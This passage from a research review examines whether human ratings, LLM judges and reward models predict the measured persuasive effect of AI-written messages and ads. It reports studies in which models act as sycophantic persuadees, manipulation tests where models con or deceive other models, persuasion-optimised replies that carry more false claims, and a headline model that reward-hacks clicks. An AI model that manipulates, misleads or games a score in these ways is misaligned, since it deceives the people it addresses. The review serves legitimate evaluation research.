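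The meta-analysis therefore pooled ratings with measured effects, although ratings were a small part of the total. It classified both ratings as attitude outcomes. The researchers tested whether the results depended on the language model, the subject, and whether the text was a single message or a conversation, but not whether they depended on the type of outcome.

After adjusting for subject and format, the researchers estimated that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the newer GPT-4 models by 0.22 standard deviations. Mixing ratings and effects could explain this odd result. Two of the five comparisons for the older models were ratings, and none of those for GPT-4 were. If AI text does better on ratings than on effects, including the ratings would make the older models look more persuasive than they are. But the result could also be chance, because they estimated six numbers from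 12 comparisons. Repeating the analysis without the two ratings would be a simple check.

According to Carrillo and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found that AI communicators were about as persuasive as humans overall, but weaker at changing people's intentions than their perceptions and attitudes. If that also holds for current models, a favourable rating would be a worse predictor of what people do than of what they think.

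### A test that compares individual messages

None of these experiments reports a correlation between ratings and effects across messages, and there appears to be no published one for AI-written text. The data from Caffier and colleagues could supply only a rough estimate. Of the 600 posts in their first experiment, 576 were aimed at particular audiences and had only four or five readers each on average. The other 24 were generic and had about 55 readers each, but 24 posts are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation. The same people gave both the ratings and the donations, which could inflate the correlation.

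A suitable experiment could be small. Researchers could have language models write 100 messages, 20 on each of five proposals. About 20 people would rate each message for persuasiveness. A different group would state their agreement with the five proposals, read one randomly chosen message about each, and state their agreement again. The researchers would then correlate the messages' average ratings with their readers' average changes in agreement, comparing only messages about the same proposal. They would not need a control group, because they would only compare messages with each other.

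The number of readers an experiment needs depends mainly on how much the messages' true effects differ. The table shows how many readers are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between average ratings and true effects. It assumes that this correlation is .4, which gives a hit rate of 63%, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 13.4 points, as in the earlier example.

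| Standard deviation of true effects | Readers per message | People, if each reads five messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3.42 points | 16 | 320 |
| 2 points | 45 | 900 |
| 1 point | 179 | 3,580 |

The first row uses the spread that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for political messages in their 2024 experiment. With that spread, the study would need about 420 participants, including 100 who rate 20 messages each. That is fewer than either donation experiment had. But incoherent messages increased the spread in the 2024 experiment. Messages from current models would probably differ less, so the second or third row is a safer estimate.

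Even a successful experiment of this size would estimate the correlation only roughly. If it found exactly the expected correlation, the 95% confidence interval after correcting for noise in the effects would run from about .12 to .65, equivalent to hit rates of 54% to 72%. Detecting a weaker correlation of .25, equivalent to the 58% hit rate in O'Keefe's review, would take about 250 messages and 4,000 readings even with the widest spread in the table.

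## Language models as judges of persuasion, checked against people

A language model could replace the 100 raters in an experiment like the one just described, and it could rate thousands of messages as easily as a hundred. Researchers can check such an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's ratings of the same messages or with how much the messages persuaded people, and a judge can pass one check but fail the other.

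### Agreement with people's ratings

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had a language model write arguments for banning single-use plastics and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge pairs of them. To check the judge, they had 288 people choose the better argument in ten pairs each, drawn from a set of 50. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. GPT-5-mini's choice matched the majority's 72% of the time.

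The gap between these two figures exaggerates how well the model does relative to a person, because the model's 72% is agreement with the majority, while the 56% is agreement between two individuals. Agreeing with a majority is easier. Suppose that people split in the same proportion on every pair. Two people agree if both pick the more popular argument or both pick the other one, so 56% agreement implies a split of about 67 to 33 (.67² + .33² ≈ .56). A random person would then agree with the majority 67% of the time, close to the model's 72%, and the model would agree with a random person about 58% of the time. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 72% runs from about 58% to 83%, so the model may be no better than a typical person at matching the majority.

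Low agreement between people seems normal for this question. In Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, 3,234 people compared excerpts from debates about British politics. Their agreement was .19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with .12 for the plastics arguments. Averages can still be informative despite this disagreement. In the debate study, the average judgments ranked all nine AI debaters above all 13 human debaters, who were computer science students.

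GPT-4o did somewhat better on short explanations of why one argument was stronger than another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), its choices matched 77% of 211 human verdicts on such explanations.

An LLM judge may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a panel when an advertiser wants to know which draft the panel would prefer. But agreement with a panel is very weak evidence that the judge can tell which argument has the larger effect. Suppose the majority of a panel picks that argument in 60% of pairs, and the judge agrees with the majority in 72%. The judge could be right in anywhere from 32% of pairs, if it disagrees only when the majority is right, to 88%, if it disagrees only when the majority is wrong. If its disagreements are unrelated to the arguments' effects, it is right in about 54% (.72 × .60 + .28 × .40).

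People and models can also agree because they share a bias. In the main analysis by Bamberger and colleagues, length alone accounted for 48% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's ranking of the plastics arguments. If people also favour longer arguments, this shared preference would raise their agreement with the model whether or not longer arguments change more minds.

### Replies that changed a poster's mind

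On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, posters award deltas to replies that change their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used these deltas in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* to test eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same post. One reply in each pair had earned a delta without further discussion, and the other had not. Each model saw one reply at a time, played the part of the poster, and decided whether the reply had changed its view.

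The models misjudged between 41% (GPT-5.5) and 46% (GPT-4o-mini) of the replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .18 for GPT-5.5 and .08 for GPT-4o-mini. Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, kappa equals 1 minus twice the error rate.

If we choose the reply in each pair that the model accepted, and toss a coin when it accepted both or neither, the expected hit rate equals the share of correct verdicts, 54% to 59%. That is close to the 58% that O'Keefe found for human ratings, though the texts and outcomes were very different. The models might have done better if they had compared the two replies directly, since a yes-or-no verdict on each doesn't show how close the decision was.

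How easily the models gave in varied far more than how often they were right. Chen and colleagues also had the models act as observers and predict whether the reply would change the poster's view. The percentages of accepted replies in this table follow from the error rates they report:

| Model and role | Replies accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the poster | 80% | 46% |
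| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an observer | 20% | 47% |
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 33% | 44% |

All eight models were harder to persuade as observers than when playing the poster. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster brings out a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it. Whatever the reason, a finding that a text "persuaded" Gemini 80% of the time would mostly reflect the wording of the instructions. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so matching answers from two simulated persuadees are not independent evidence about people.

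Some features of a reply went with success for both people and models, and others did not:

| Feature of the reply | Deltas from people | Acceptance by models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | More likely | More likely |
| Contains links | More likely | More likely |
| Uses words that the post did not | More likely | Less likely |
| Uses definite words such as "certainly" | Slightly more likely | No clear difference |
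| Uses "we" and "our" | No clear difference | Less likely |

The most interesting difference is in the third row, where posters seem to have rewarded replies that brought up something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. An LLM judge with this preference would tend to reject the unfamiliar arguments that a campaign might most want to find.

The evidence for other differences is weaker. Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to formatting such as bullet points, but the estimated association was about the same size for people. It was statistically significant only for the models, whose analysis combined verdicts from all eight. Their sample also cannot establish their claim that long posts made models more resistant than people. Every pair contains one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, so the share of deltas is 50% for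 both long and short posts.

Models seemed to undervalue emotion. Replies that appealed only to emotion earned deltas 42% of the time, but the models accepted them only 24% of the time on average. There were only about 60 such replies, though, and another language model had classified them. When replies combined emotion with an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, the models accepted more of them (49%) than earned deltas (43%).

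A delta is an imperfect measure of persuasion. It is a public acknowledgement by someone who invited strangers to argue, and who may be more open than most people to changing their mind or admitting that they have. The replies were not randomly assigned. A poster may award a delta to the first reply that makes a good point and ignore, or never read, a later one that makes it just as well. Posters also award the same delta for a small concession as for a complete reversal.

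Because of these problems, even a perfect judge of persuasion would appear to make mistakes. The study also compares the models only with the posters, so it is unclear whether other human readers would have guessed the deltas better. The study is good evidence against treating a model's reaction as a copy of a particular person's, but weaker evidence about how well models could predict a message's average effect.

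### When the judge can read the reaction

A much more favourable result comes from the same forum. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 score conversations between posters and people who disagreed with them. Its scores for persuasive effect had an area under the curve (AUC) of 96%, which means that a randomly chosen successful conversation had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, compared with 50% for guessing.

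The judge had an advantage over the models in the other study because it could read the poster's responses, and it was instructed to assess the effect from them. If a poster writes "You're right, I hadn't thought of that", the judge only has to recognise agreement rather than predict it.

Han and colleagues also removed the poster's last message and had a simulated persuadee write a replacement, which the judge then scored. The results were much closer to chance:

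| Last message in the conversation | AUC for persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Written by the poster | 96% |
| Written by a simulated persuadee with a profile of the poster | 67% |
| Written by a simulated persuadee without a profile | 61% |

Even 67% may overstate how well a model can forecast persuasion. The conversations still included the poster's earlier messages, which may have shown the poster starting to change their mind. They were also about different posts, so a model could score well by recognising which posters were easy to convince. Chen and colleagues ruled this out by comparing replies to the same post.

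The 96% result is still useful, because researchers who run conversations between chatbots and people could use such a judge to find the ones in which somebody says they have changed their mind. But in the Ψ-Bench test itself, the judge scores conversations with simulated persuadees. It can correctly score a simulated persuadee as having given in even when a real person would have held out.

Han and colleagues tried to check this with five people, who held 50 conversations with a chatbot. Simulated versions of the same people then talked to the same chatbot about the same topics. The average effect scores were similar (4.9 out of 9 for people and 4.8 for the simulations), and the paired scores correlated at .45. But the LLM judge produced both sets of scores, so this compares how people and simulations talk, not how much their opinions changed. The averages were also similar partly because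 the researchers had told the simulated persuadees in debates to hold their ground, since language models are too easily influenced.

### Predicting changes in belief

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured changes in people's beliefs directly. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful (for example, encouraging risky investments) or benign. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

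Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at .38 to .46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

Shen and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that the conversations contain real information about belief change. They may, but the first rating could explain much of the result. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise, and an unusually high first answer tends to be followed by a lower one. If first and second ratings have the same spread and correlate at *ρ*, first ratings correlate with the change at

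−√((1 − *ρ*)/2)

For a *ρ* of .7, this is −.39. A forecaster would then match the weakest of the four models, and come close to the best, by ignoring the conversations and predicting only that high ratings would fall and low ones would rise. Testing predictions from the first rating alone would show how much the conversations improve the predictions.

GPT-4o rated the persuasiveness of each conversation in the same data from 1 to 5, following instructions from an earlier test. These ratings had a rank correlation of .14 with the size of the change in belief, regardless of direction, and .10 with the change when direction was counted. Eight other scores, including several designed to detect manipulation or deception, had correlations between −.05 and .04 with the size of the change.

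An LLM judge's rating of a conversation's persuasiveness was therefore a weak predictor of whether the person changed. Models asked to predict the change did better, but they were also given the person's own first rating. Each conversation involved a different person, so these are mainly correlations between people, and individual changes are noisy. Both ratings and predictions might do better when averaged over many readers of the same message.

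In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects. The predicted average effects correlated with the measured ones at .85, and at .90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the model's training data. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

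This is the best evidence that a language model can forecast how a text or question will affect a group of people. It compares predictions with the results of randomized experiments, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers. But a high correlation across many experiments may not help anyone choose between messages within one of them. Suppose three messages in one experiment have effects of 9, 10 and 11 points, and three in another have effects of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 10 and 9 for the first experiment and 3, 2 and 1 for the second has a correlation of .92 with the true effects, even though it ranks the messages in both experiments backwards.

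The evidence is less encouraging for the narrower task. *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) found that models simulated persuasion barely better than chance, although they were much better at writing persuasive text. Anthropic's 2024 attempt to automate its own test also failed to reproduce the results from people. Both findings concern older models, but GPT-5.5's 41% error rate on Reddit replies suggests that the problem persists in newer ones.

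### Nine automated tests of the same models

Developers mostly use automated tests to compare models, not individual messages. A test could be poor at judging single texts and still rank models correctly if its errors average out. In a study published in October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues examined whether such tests at least agree on the ranking. They adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee in tests that needed a simulated one, and GPT-4o was the judge in tests that needed an LLM judge.

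Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests gave reliable scores, and the average rank correlation between them was .25. Correcting for random error raised this only to .29, so running each test for longer would not make their rankings agree.

Most of the agreement came from the weaker models. The average correlation was .35 among the ten smaller or older models, but zero (confidence interval −.16 to .19) among the five most capable, which are the models that safety rules are mainly about.

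The eight reliable tests involve very different tasks. The last column shows how closely each test's ranking of the models followed their general capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general capability with two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and the other of following instructions.

| Task for the model | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a simulated persuadee's support for an opinion | Rational persuasion | .90 |
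| Explain why one argument is better than another | Rational persuasion | .65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational persuasion | .63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | Rational persuasion | .58 |
| Make another model say a codeword (MakeMeSay) | Manipulation | .58 |
| Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Rational persuasion | .50 |
| Con another model out of money (MakeMePay) | Manipulation | −.04 |
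| Convince another model of a false claim | Manipulation | −.57 |

The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of .56 with one another. The three tests of manipulation averaged only .03 with one another and correlated no better with the other tests. This division is only suggestive, because Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

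General capability explains part of the agreement between the tests. Removing its influence from the rankings lowered the average correlation across all eight tests from .25 to .15. The first test in the table correlated more strongly with the capability score than with any other persuasion test. A developer who used that test to track persuasion might mostly be tracking its models' general capability, though more capable models may also actually be more persuasive.

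Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay, which counted as a score of zero. Leaving out refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation from .25 to .34. This increase understates the effect of refusals, because models can also refuse indirectly. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

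A model can therefore score low on manipulation because it is bad at it or because it refuses to try. The combined score may be what matters for the public version of a chatbot. If someone might steal the model or remove its safeguards, how well it manipulates when it does try is more relevant. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately.

These comparisons between tests don't show which test is right about people, but they do limit how accurate the tests can be as a group. If eight rankings have an average correlation of .25 with one another, their average correlation with any other ranking can be at most √((1 + 7 × .25)/8), or about .59. So if the fifteen models had a single true ranking by persuasiveness, the tests could not, on average, match it closely. One of the tests still might, and there may be no such ranking, since a model can be good at arguing for a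 policy and bad at extracting money.

When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model as the persuadee in two of the tests, the rankings stayed similar, with correlations of .77 and .83. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks. But language models resemble each other more than they resemble the posters on ChangeMyView, so both persuadees could be swayed by arguments that would not persuade people. Even closer agreement between the two models would therefore not have established that the rankings are accurate.

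## Tests of messages selected or trained on a predictor of persuasion

Researchers can also test a predictor of persuasion, such as people's ratings or a model's scores, by using it to choose messages and measuring whether those messages change views more than messages picked at random. This requires precise estimates of the average effect of only two groups of messages, rather than the effect of every message. It also directly shows how much a campaign would gain by relying on the predictor.

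### How much a predictor should gain

If a campaign runs the highest-scoring of *k* messages instead of a random one, the expected gain is

gain = *r* × *σ* × *m*

where *r* is the message-level correlation between scores and true effects, *σ* is the standard deviation of the true effects, and *m* is the average highest value in *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. A message that scores one standard deviation above average has a true effect that is *r* × *σ* above average, on average. The highest of ten scores is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the expected gain is 1.54 times as large.

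The table gives the gains if true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Messages to choose from | *m* | Gain if *r* = .1 | Gain if *r* = .25 | Gain if *r* = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

Selecting from ten messages gains 0.77 points with a predictor whose correlation is .5, and 0.15 points with one whose correlation is .1. Matching the stronger predictor's gain from two messages would take about 250 messages with the weaker one. A language model can write 250 drafts in minutes, so selecting from that many is now practical.

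If individual changes have a standard deviation of 13.4 points, as in the earlier examples, an experiment needs about 4,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain of 0.77 points, and about 119,000 per group for the gain of 0.15 points. An experiment of ordinary size that finds no benefit from choosing messages by ratings therefore can't rule out a small one.

### People choosing among AI messages

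Two of the three experiments in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested messages that people had chosen as the most likely to persuade. The three experiments had 4,829 participants in all. For the first of the two, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places. Each of 300 people read five of these, picked at random, and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. New participants read a random AI message, an AI message that someone had chosen, a message by a human writer or an unrelated text. They rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The second experiment repeated this with a ban on assault weapons.

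| | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a random AI message | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Effect of a chosen AI message | 5.04 | 2.35 |
| Effect of a human-written message | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Advantage of chosen over random AI messages | 1.45 | 0.52 |
| 95% confidence interval for the advantage | −0.43 to 3.34 | −0.70 to 1.74 |

The first three rows are comparisons with the control group. The advantage comes from a separate analysis, so it differs slightly from the gap between the first two rows.

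Chosen messages did better in both experiments, but neither difference was significant. Combining the experiments gives an advantage of 0.94 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88. This comparison involved about 1,575 people, roughly half the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

If the true advantage is 0.94 points, the formula implies that *r* × *σ* is about 0.8. If the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, people's choices would correlate with them at about .40. With the standard deviation of 3.42 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2024, the correlation would be .24, close to the .25 implied by O'Keefe's review. The confidence interval is also compatible with choices no better than random.

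Two features of the experiment may have made the choices worse. One person made each choice, and averaging several people's judgments would have removed some individual errors. In the smoking experiment, the people choosing also had to support the ban already, with a score of at least 60, so they may have picked messages that appealed to other supporters, although the readers included opponents.

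### A model trained on changes in opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger project of three experiments, in which 76,977 British participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. One was to choose the models' replies with a *reward model*, which is a model that scores another model's output.

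The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone. Participants had stated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The reward model learned to predict the change in a participant's opinion from the conversation up to a given point. It was not trained on ratings of how persuasive the replies were.

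In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted change. Researchers randomly assigned participants to conversations with or without this selection.

For two of Meta's Llama models, selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model improved from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This improvement appears to be the source of the 51% they give as the largest gain from training.

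Selection helped the commercial models less. It made no difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in another. The average gain was 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. In the formula, this would mean a smaller *σ*, and even a perfect predictor adds little if the candidates are about equally good.

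Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations worked less well, adding a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. One possible reason is that these conversations often seemed persuasive because the person was easy to persuade or answered differently by chance, not because the model had argued well. The reward model could also learn from unsuccessful conversations, and it only had to compare replies to the same person.

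These results show that a predictor trained on measured changes in opinion can find more persuasive replies. The experiments did not include a predictor trained on ratings, so they do not show whether one would do worse. To compare the two directly, researchers could train two reward models on the same conversations, one to predict participants' ratings and the other to predict their changes in opinion, and use each to select replies in new conversations.

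### More persuasion and less accuracy

Selecting replies for persuasion also lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while the number of claims they made rose by 1.15 per conversation. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Training on successful conversations instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

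The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not make it more persuasive. However, the reward model scored replies only for predicted persuasion, so a false reply could still score highly.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be made by combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive. The measured effect of the top 500 was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. About 30% of the claims in these 500 conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

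The researchers made each prediction with a model that had not seen that conversation's result. Without this precaution, the top 500 would have included many conversations that did well by luck. The same problem arises when a campaign tests ten messages and reports the winner's result. If true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the winner will appear 2.2 points better than average, but its true advantage will be only about 1.1 points. To learn how good the winner is, the campaign has to test it again on new people.

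### Advertising text trained on clicks

Advertisers can train models on far more data than an opinion experiment provides, because websites record every click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained on click data. The model is part of a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to run.

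Meta paired old advertisements that had the same image, title and target audience but different text, and counted the one with the higher click rate as better. It trained a reward model to predict the better version, then trained a small Llama model to write text that the reward model scored highly. Meta also tried a reward model that predicted click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

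In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or one trained to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers with the new model had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%).

Better writing may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their text, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Because Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, the extra versions could have raised the click rate even if the average version was no better. The gain is therefore not a pure measure of how well the reward model predicted clicks.

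Other companies have trained models on A/B tests, which randomly show people different versions of a message. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra did this with marketing emails in 2024, and their model's subject lines drew more clicks than human-written ones, according to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025). That paper warns against training on ordinary records of past clicks. For example, if a news site wrote more dramatic headlines during an election, a model trained on its records might treat clicks that the election caused as an effect of the headlines.

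*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes a social network that first tried subject lines written by ChatGPT, which brought no more visits than lines produced by simple rules. The network then trained a reward model to predict which of two subject lines would have the higher click rate, and the model was right 66.85% of the time. By the earlier conversion, that equals a correlation of about .5. But each pair had one line by ChatGPT and one produced by rules, so the model could have beaten chance just by picking the kind that usually won.

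Clicks do not directly measure sales or changes in attitude. Someone may click on an advertisement out of curiosity or annoyance and leave at once, or may see it, not click, and buy the product a week later. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases are the real goal, but they used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure precisely. If 3% of viewers click and 3% of those buy something, detecting a given relative improvement in purchases takes about 34 times as many viewers as detecting the same improvement in clicks. Clicks can therefore be better training data than purchases if the two are closely enough related, but the Facebook test did not measure that relationship.

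Training a model on clicks can also make it overuse whatever happened to attract them. *From What Works to Why It Works* trained a model on A/B tests of headlines. The share of the model's headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and its vocabulary narrowed. AI researchers call this reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Meta had a milder version of the problem, in which its model tended to write too much and Meta had to penalise long text.

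This is a limit of the selection formula, which assumes that the correlation between scores and effects is the same for extreme scores as for ordinary ones. Training a model to maximise a score is like choosing from very many drafts, and some drafts may score highest because of the predictor's mistakes. The word "shocking" may have helped in tests where few headlines used it, but those tests could not show how readers would respond if almost half of all headlines did.

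### Choosing advertisements by randomized test

Instead of relying on ratings or clicks, political campaigns can test how much their advertisements change voters' opinions before broadcasting them. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 such experiments from the American elections of 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 participants. All the advertisements supported Democratic candidates or opposed Republicans. Their data include every experiment of this kind that the testing company Swayable ran for campaigns, so disappointing results are not left out.

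The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 it moved them by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The standard deviation of true effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above the mean was about 50% more effective than average.

Campaigns could not easily have identified the better advertisements by their content. Research assistants recorded features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and who delivered the message. These features explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on voting intentions within a set of elections, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. That would correspond to a correlation of .62, enough for large gains if it held for new advertisements. But the features that predicted success in one set of elections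 usually did not predict it in another. Political practitioners forecast the effects barely better than chance.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated what campaigns would gain from testing advertisements. They assumed that advertising normally costs $200 per vote gained, that each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, and that each test participant costs $2.50. The best plan was to spend more than 10% of the media budget on producing and testing alternatives.

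The next table compares their results with what the selection formula gives for ten advertisements chosen by ratings, using the same costs and treating the ratings as free.

| How the campaign chooses | Votes gained with $1 million | Votes gained with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one advertisement and runs it | 4,900 | 24,900 |
| Makes ten, chooses by ratings with *r* = .1 | 4,600 | 26,200 |
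| Makes ten, chooses by ratings with *r* = .5 | 5,900 | 33,800 |
| Tests by experiment, with the best number of advertisements and participants | 6,600 | 40,200 |

For the smaller campaign, choosing among ten advertisements using a predictor with a correlation of .1 is worse than making only one, because paying for the nine extra advertisements loses more votes than the choice gains. The larger campaign benefits even from this weak predictor, since the extra production costs are a small part of its budget. AI-written text changes this calculation because extra drafts cost almost nothing.

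The simulations depend on a barely tested assumption by Hewitt and colleagues that every advertisement's effect shrinks in the same proportion between the survey and the field. They calculate that effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. If some effects shrink more than others, the advertisement that does best in a survey may not be the best one to broadcast. If a test correlates at .9 with effects in the survey, and those effects correlate at .7 with effects on votes, the test would typically correlate with effects on votes at only about .63. Experiments on policy advertisements offer some reassurance, because the advertisements that did better in a first test also tended to do better six months later.

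Campaigns can use both ratings and experiments. Suppose a language model writes 100 drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that ratings correlate with these effects at .25, and that the campaign can test ten drafts with a standard error of 1 point each, which takes about 1,800 readers in all.

| Method | Expected gain over a random draft |
|---|---|
| Run the highest-rated of the 100 drafts | 0.6 points |
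| Test ten random drafts and run the winner | 1.1 points |
| Test the ten highest-rated drafts and run the winner | 1.5 points |

The ratings are a poor substitute for the experiment here, but they improve its result by more than a third by providing better drafts to test. *LOLA* (2024) found a similar benefit for news headlines, measured by clicks. Even the best language models it tested sometimes mispredicted which headline readers would prefer. But in simulations based on a large set of past A/B tests, combining a model's predictions with live testing did better than ordinary A/B tests or a method that learned only from live clicks.
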